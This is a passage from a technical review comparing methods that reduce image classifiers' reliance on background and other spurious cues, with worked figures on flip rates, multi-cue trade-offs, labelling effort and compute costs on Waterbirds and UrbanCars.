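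For true labels $y_i$ and predictions $\hat y_i$, with 0 for the background and 1 and 2 for the two kinds of bird, they define

$$\text{Flip} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq 0,\ \hat y_i \neq 0,\ \hat y_i \neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq 0\}}$$

This is the share of bird pixels that the model labels as the wrong kind of bird. "Missed" pixels are those it labels as background. CutMix here means an augmentation that changes only background regions.

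| Encoder and training | Flipped, 50% matching | Flipped, 95% matching | Missed, 50% matching | Missed, 95% matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 5.7% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50, group DRO | 5.4% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 5.1% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Transformer, standard | 6.1% | 10.0% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Transformer, group DRO | 4.5% | 11.5% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
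| Transformer, CutMix | 3.9% | 10.0% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

With the stronger correlation, the models still found nearly all of the bird but gave it the wrong label much more often. Neither group DRO nor the altered backgrounds prevented this. In some images, a model labelled one part of a bird as landbird and another as waterbird.

The effect was weaker on photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, where the stronger correlation increased flips in six of the eight combinations of encoder and training method and reduced them in two. With standard training, flips rose from 8.4% to 11.6% for the ResNet-50 and from 2.5% to 3.3% for the transformer. In both networks, missed pixels were about as common as flips, or more common.

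Achara and colleagues also replaced the background with a uniform colour at test time, using the true masks. The models trained on the stronger correlation still tended to flip more pixels than the others, especially on Waterbirds. Training on the stronger correlation had therefore also made them worse at telling the birds themselves apart, which hiding the background at test time does not fix.

The reverse test, in which the bird was painted over and the background left intact, is harder to interpret. The models still outlined the bird well, which Achara and colleagues take as evidence that the background alone is enough to locate it. But the uniform fill leaves a bird-shaped patch that the models could have outlined instead.

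They also propose a warning score for use without true labels. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two kinds of bird at a pixel, the score is

$$r = -\sum_{k=1}^{2} q_k \log q_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{p_1 + p_2}$$

averaged over all pixels that the model labels as bird. It is highest, at 0.69, when the two kinds are equally likely. Flips were rare in the tenth of images with the lowest scores and most common in the tenth with the highest. But the score would miss a model that is confidently wrong because of the background.

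### Removing one of several cues

Waterbirds has one planted cue, but a real picture may contain several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues created UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars, to study this. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each independently match the car's class in 95% of training images. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

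Worst-group accuracy mainly reflects the last of these groups, so it can hide changes in the others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues therefore report three gaps: the drop in accuracy when only the background is unusual, when only the second object is unusual, and when both are. They found that many methods reduce a model's reliance on one cue but increase its reliance on the other. In Alavi's tests, for example, JTT closed the background gap but widened the second-object gap to 16.4 points, even as worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 71.2%.

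Alavi shows how both can happen in a simple linear model. If a feature agrees with the class in a share $\rho$ of training images, logistic regression gives it a strength of

$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

Each group's total is the sum of the strengths of the features that agree with the class, minus the strengths of the cues that conflict with it. The model classifies the group correctly if this total is above zero. A cue that training has randomised has a strength of zero.

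Suppose the car's shape agrees with the class in 90% of images, a strength of 2.2, and each cue agrees in 95%, a strength of 2.9. The table shows the totals when the shape is correct.

| Group | Both cues active | Second object randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Only the background conflicts | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Only the second object conflicts | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
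| Both cues conflict | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

Randomising the second object makes the model fail when only the background conflicts, because the object had been compensating for the misleading background. But the lowest total rises from −3.7 to −0.7, so worst-group accuracy cannot fall. In this model, the background has the same strength before and after the correction, so a wider gap doesn't prove that the model has come to rely more on the remaining cue.

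The same pattern appeared in a version of Waterbirds to which Alavi added a watermark that matched the class in 90% of training images. Swapping the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

Swapping only the backgrounds, a partial correction, was also sensitive to bad edits. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edited pictures contained a bird of the wrong class.

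Li, Evtimov and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, uses a separate augmentation for each cue. It needs no cue labels for individual images, but someone must list the types of cue in advance. Alavi's method reached 94.1% on UrbanCars when it could choose from the benchmark's own background and object swaps, but 72.0% with generated edits. DFR reached 86.9%.

### The value of context

A correction that removes every cue can still be the wrong choice, because context is often useful evidence. In Alavi's pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial cues, standard training reached 99.2% accuracy on test images with the same correlations, while the animal alone was enough for only about 73%. If the correlations hold wherever the model is used, ignoring them lowers accuracy by about 26 points.

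BAP weakens the encoder's ability to recognize scenes as well as the link between birds and backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas tested the BAP-trained encoder zero-shot on photographs from 24 of the scene categories used as backgrounds in its training. Mean accuracy was 27%, down from 89% with the original CLIP encoder.

| Category | Original CLIP | After BAP |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 76% | 94% |
| Waterbird | 68% | 75% |
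| Classroom | 93% | 0% |
| Canyon | 92% | 1% |
| Ocean | 81% | 1% |
| Pond | 90% | 41% |
| Windmill | 97% | 70% |
| Igloo | 93% | 81% |

The encoder had been trained to ignore exactly these scenes, so the loss may be smaller for other scenes. Zaazou and Thomas consider the loss acceptable for wildlife cameras, where the model should represent a species the same way at every site. They advise against using BAP where the surroundings determine the meaning, as when the same arm movement could be part of a golf swing or a signal to a taxi.

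In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) try to keep evidence from both the object and its context. Their method, RCOR, locates the object first, models it and its context separately, and combines the results with a rule that has no trained parameters. They report better results for both supervised classifiers and VLMs, on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds, even without fine-tuning.

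Separating the evidence makes it possible to limit the influence of context, but some conflicts remain. If the object's appearance $o$ and the context $c$ are independent within each class, then for two classes $y$ and $y'$

$$\log\frac{P(y \mid o, c)}{P(y' \mid o, c)} = \log\frac{P(o \mid y)}{P(o \mid y')} + \log\frac{P(y \mid c)}{P(y' \mid c)}$$

Suppose 95% of birds on water are waterbirds, so a lake adds 2.9 to the log-odds of "waterbird". A clear view of a landbird might add −6, which outweighs the lake, but a distant, blurred view might add only −1. The lake would then cause this landbird to be misclassified, although the same rule would correctly identify most blurred birds on lakes. When the bird itself is ambiguous, any way of combining the evidence has to trade errors on landbirds over water against errors on waterbirds.

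The approach also depends on finding the object. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), which describes an earlier method of this kind, found that locating the object before recognising it worked on many datasets, but that object detectors were too limited on others. Janouskova and colleagues report that locating the object first now works even in scenes as complex as ImageNet's.

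## What region-level analysis costs

Region-level methods have to find the object or the cue, which takes labelling time, computing time or both. A few hours of labelling or a longer training run is needed only once, but a method that computes a mask for every new image adds computing time for as long as the model is in use.

### Labels and masks

AutoBackSwap, which pastes objects onto new backgrounds, needs labels to train its detector. For Waterbirds, one annotator labeled 287 images, 6% of the training set, by marking which patches of a 16 × 16 grid contained the bird. This took just over four hours, or about 50 seconds per image, with a tool that Roder and Schweighofer wrote for the purpose. At that rate, marking all 4,795 training images would take about 67 hours.

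A coarser grid would probably be quicker to label, but worst-group accuracy dropped substantially with 8 × 8 or 4 × 4 patches, even with more labelled images. Grids finer than 16 × 16 helped modestly, and only with enough labelled images.

An alternative is SAM 3, a general segmentation model that finds objects from a text prompt and needs no new labels. Roder and Schweighofer say it is about 30 times the size of their detector. The ratio is uncertain because in one appendix they name EfficientNet-B0 as the detector, and in another they name ResNet-50, which has about five times as many parameters. The segmenter also runs only once per training image, so its size matters less than the ratio suggests.

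SAM 3 failed to find the dog in fewer than 0.1% of the Spawrious images, so a separate detector would add little there. For their tests on that dataset, Roder and Schweighofer imitated hand labelling by converting SAM 3's masks for 400 images into patch labels. They labelled patches by hand only for Waterbirds. They expect a dedicated detector to be more useful for industrial or scientific images, which may look very different from SAM 3's training data.

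BAP, which trains an encoder to ignore backgrounds, normally uses about 5,000 segmented birds, each pasted on five backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas found that 50 birds were enough to come within 3% of the full set's worst-group accuracy if each appeared on at least 16 backgrounds. This reduces the number of pasted pictures from 25,000 to 800. With only two backgrounds per bird, BAP needed about 500 birds to reach 90% of its peak worst-group accuracy and about 3,000 to reach the peak. Extra backgrounds, which need no masks, can therefore replace most of the segmented birds.

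At 50 seconds each, 50 birds would take about 42 minutes to label. The actual time would be longer, because BAP's standard masks follow the bird's outline and take longer to draw than patch labels.

### Errors in the masks

Automatic masks are often too large or too small. Zaazou and Thomas simulated both errors by expanding the birds' masks by 15 pixels or shrinking them by 21. They also tried bounding boxes. The table gives BAP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the training set contains no minority groups.

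| Mask | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| Too large | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| Too small | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| Bounding box | 82.5% | 78.9% |

They conclude that losing the edges of the bird is better than including some of its old background. But masks that were too small did only 0.5 to 0.6 points better than masks that were too large, and results varied by 1.4 to 1.7 points between runs. The boxes provide stronger evidence that the old background does harm, since they include the most of it and lowered accuracy by 9 to 14 points. BAP with boxes was still far more accurate than the original CLIP encoder, which reached 24.5% in the main test.

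AutoBackSwap showed a clearer pattern in the opposite direction. Roder and Schweighofer generated patch labels from the exact Waterbirds masks under three rules, counting a patch as bird if it contained a single bird pixel, if at least 25% of it was bird, or only if all of it was. The 25% rule came closest to the hand-made labels. Worst-group accuracy fell slightly under the single-pixel rule, which makes masks too large, and sharply under the strictest rule, which makes them too small.

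The difference between the two methods probably comes from where they get their backgrounds. AutoBackSwap takes them from the training pictures, so a mask that is too small can put part of a waterbird into a picture labelled "landbird". BAP takes them from Places365, a separate collection of scenes, so a mask that is too small cannot leave part of the original bird in the new background. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it suggests that people labelling patches for AutoBackSwap should mark doubtful ones as bird.

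### Computing before and during training

RaVL is the only one of these training methods with separate timings for its stages. On ten small test settings, Varma and colleagues needed an average of 24.5 seconds to compute the region embeddings on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Clustering and scoring the regions took 3.4 seconds on a CPU. The region-aware loss added 0.15 seconds to each training step.

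For a training set of 10,000 images, with their batch size of 128 and their maximum of 100 passes through the data, the extra training time is

$$\left\lceil\frac{10{,}000}{128}\right\rceil \times 100 = 7{,}900 \text{ steps}, \qquad 7{,}900 \times 0.15\text{ s} = 1{,}185\text{ s} \approx 20\text{ minutes}$$

This is an upper limit at that step time, because training stops early when the model no longer improves. The discovery stage adds only 28 seconds.

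The 20 minutes include only the time the loss adds. RaVL looks for cues in an already fine-tuned model and then fine-tunes a new one, so the user also needs a second training run. Varma and colleagues call the overhead small but do not say how long a training step takes without the loss. The loss would make training 10% slower if that step takes 1.5 seconds, and 50% slower if it takes 0.3 seconds.

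The small test settings may also understate the computing time needed at scale. The 24.5 seconds do not include finding the regions, because they came with the test data. In practice, a region proposal network would have to process every validation image. Varma and colleagues say this step takes little computation but do not report how long it takes. Each training step would also take longer with more regions per image or a larger encoder.

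The computation needed for clustering is likely to grow faster than the dataset, because K-Medoids and the silhouette score both rely on distances between pairs of regions. Doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples the number of pairs. When Varma and colleagues applied RaVL to 19,850 photographs of scenes, they had to simplify this stage. Ten regions per photograph, for example, would give 198,500 regions and 19.7 billion pairs. Storing one distance per pair would take about 79 gigabytes at four bytes each.

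RaVL also needs more clusterings as the number of classes grows. It usually tries every number of clusters from two to five times the number of classes, which takes 16 clusterings for five classes but 1,192 for the 397 kinds of scene. For the scenes, Varma and colleagues instead fixed the number of clusters at 794 and used CLARA, a faster version of K-Medoids that works on samples of the data. They measured RaVL's precision only with the full procedure, so the accuracy of this faster procedure is unknown.

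Training time grows more predictably. With a million images and 100 passes, the same 0.15 seconds per step would add about 33 hours.

The other papers give only totals. Zaazou and Thomas report about 12 hours on one L40S GPU for a complete run of 11 procedures with two encoders. This averages 33 minutes per procedure and encoder, but BAP probably takes longer because some of the other procedures are zero-shot and need no training. They kept up to 20,000 background pictures in memory because reading them from disk was slow.

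BAP can spread its training compute over several tasks, because each new task needs only a linear layer. On Waterbirds, this layer reached its best accuracy after about five passes through the data.

Roder and Schweighofer estimate that all their main experiments, including the baselines, took 300 GPU-hours, so it is unclear how much of that AutoBackSwap itself used. Its detector and generative network can process each training image once, before the classifier trains with the ordinary loss. Roder and Schweighofer chose AOT-GAN partly for speed, since diffusion models need dozens of steps to fill each image.

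### Time per image in use

RaVL, AutoBackSwap and BAP change only training, so the finished model classifies an image as fast as an uncorrected model of the same size. Roder and Schweighofer decided against cutting out the object at test time partly because it would slow classification. BAP's encoder recognises scenes poorly, so a system that also needs to recognise them would have to run the original encoder as well.

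Masking at test time adds computation for every image. Zawish and Davy timed MARS, which blackens the background before CLIP classifies the image. The table gives milliseconds per image for their original version and for a faster one that segments 128 images at once.

| Step | Original | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| First pass through CLIP, all 256 patches | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Segmentation | 28.5 | 0.8 |
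| Second pass, 128 patches | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Total | 55.2 | 27.5 |

MARS needs two passes through CLIP because it uses the embeddings from the first to find the object. Ordinary CLIP needs only one pass, so masking originally made it 3.5 times slower. Even if segmentation took no time, the two passes would take 26.7 milliseconds, 1.7 times as long as the unmodified model. FastV, which drops patches during a single pass, takes 12.4 milliseconds.

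The faster version depends on processing many images together. An earlier GPU version segmented one image at a time and took 161 milliseconds per image for segmentation alone, far longer than the CPU, because it kept stopping to pass data back to the CPU. Zawish and Davy removed these stops and grouped the images into batches. Batching suits classifying a stored collection, but a camera that delivers ten pictures a second would need about 13 seconds to fill a batch of 128.

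The 27.5-millisecond figure also combines CLIP passes timed one image at a time with segmentation timed in batches. CLIP usually takes less time per image in batches, so the slowdown on a large collection could differ from the reported factor of 1.75.

On 300 images from each of three datasets, the faster segmentation gave worst-group accuracy as high as the original's or higher, even though its masks overlapped the original ones by only 60% to 68% (intersection divided by union). A still faster version, which reused part of the calculation across a whole dataset, cut segmentation time to 0.14 milliseconds. Its worst-group accuracy ranged from 9.4% below the original to 21.8% above it in relative terms, so Zawish and Davy do not recommend it yet.

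They suggest finding the object partway through the first pass and continuing with fewer patches, which would avoid the second pass. Nobody has tested this. It might correct less, since Wang and Lu found that replacing background patches usually stops working a little past the middle of a network.

For a million images, ordinary CLIP would take about 4.4 hours, the original MARS 15.3 hours and the faster version 7.6 hours. RaVL's loss adds 20 minutes to training. The original MARS, which takes an extra 39.5 milliseconds per image, would exceed that added time after about 30,000 images, and the faster version after about 100,000. The comparison is rough, because the hardware may differ and the 20 minutes don't include RaVL's second training run.

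Checking in advance whether masking is likely to help takes little time by comparison. The SIM score needs about 200 images, which would take about nine seconds to encode and segment at the original speeds.

Among other test-time methods, SegDebias searches for a balanced background, which requires repeated passes through CLIP for each picture. The zero-shot version of A² adds only a pass through a small model to choose the crop, so it should add less time than MARS.

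### Comparison with image-level methods

Image-level methods also add no time per image after training, except those that edit embeddings at test time. Their main burden is labeling. The table compares what each method needs on Waterbirds beyond the class labels, excluding labels used only to choose settings.

| Method | Additional labels | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group of all 4,795 training images | Whole network |
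| DFR | Groups of the held-out images | Last layer |
| AFR | None | Last layer |
| AutoBackSwap | Patches in 287 images | Detector and whole network |
| BAP | Masks for 50 to 5,000 birds | Encoder, then a linear layer |
| MARS | None | Nothing |

A group label is much quicker to give than a set of patch labels, because the annotator only has to decide whether the background is water or land. None of these papers reports how long group labelling takes. In the four hours that AutoBackSwap's labels required, an annotator could label all 4,795 training images for group DRO at three seconds each, or the 1,199 validation images for DFR at 12 seconds each. Group labelling therefore probably takes a similar amount of work to AutoBackSwap's patch labelling, and DFR may well need less.

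An annotator can mark the birds in an image without knowing that water is the spurious cue, but needs to know this to assign images to groups.

Retraining the last layer takes less computing time than any other correction that involves training. In their version of DFR, Zaazou and Thomas use half of the validation set to choose among seven regularisation strengths. They then fit the last layer ten times on balanced samples from the other half and average the results. Each fit is a logistic regression on at most a few hundred embeddings. For AFR, they try six settings and train the layer for 100 iterations. This retraining takes less than a minute once the embeddings exist, whereas group DRO takes the time of a full training run plus up to 5%.

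Collecting minority examples can take more resources than labeling or computing. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 images of waterbirds on land, a group that makes up 1.2% of the training set. Collecting that many at the training set's rate would mean gathering about 11,400 images and checking the backgrounds of the roughly 2,600 that show waterbirds. AutoBackSwap and BAP avoid this search by creating such images.

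Region-level methods can also rely on group labels or minority examples. Roder and Schweighofer tuned AutoBackSwap and the baselines by hand, using both average and worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. They tuned on the version of Waterbirds with minority groups and kept the same settings for the version without them. The comparison between methods is still fair, but a user who has no minority examples could not repeat the tuning. RaVL's discovery stage also works best on validation images that break the correlation.

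BAP seems to depend less on such data. Zaazou and Thomas took most of BAP's settings from common practice for fine-tuning transformers and report that the results were not sensitive to them. In their test without minority groups, the validation set had none either.
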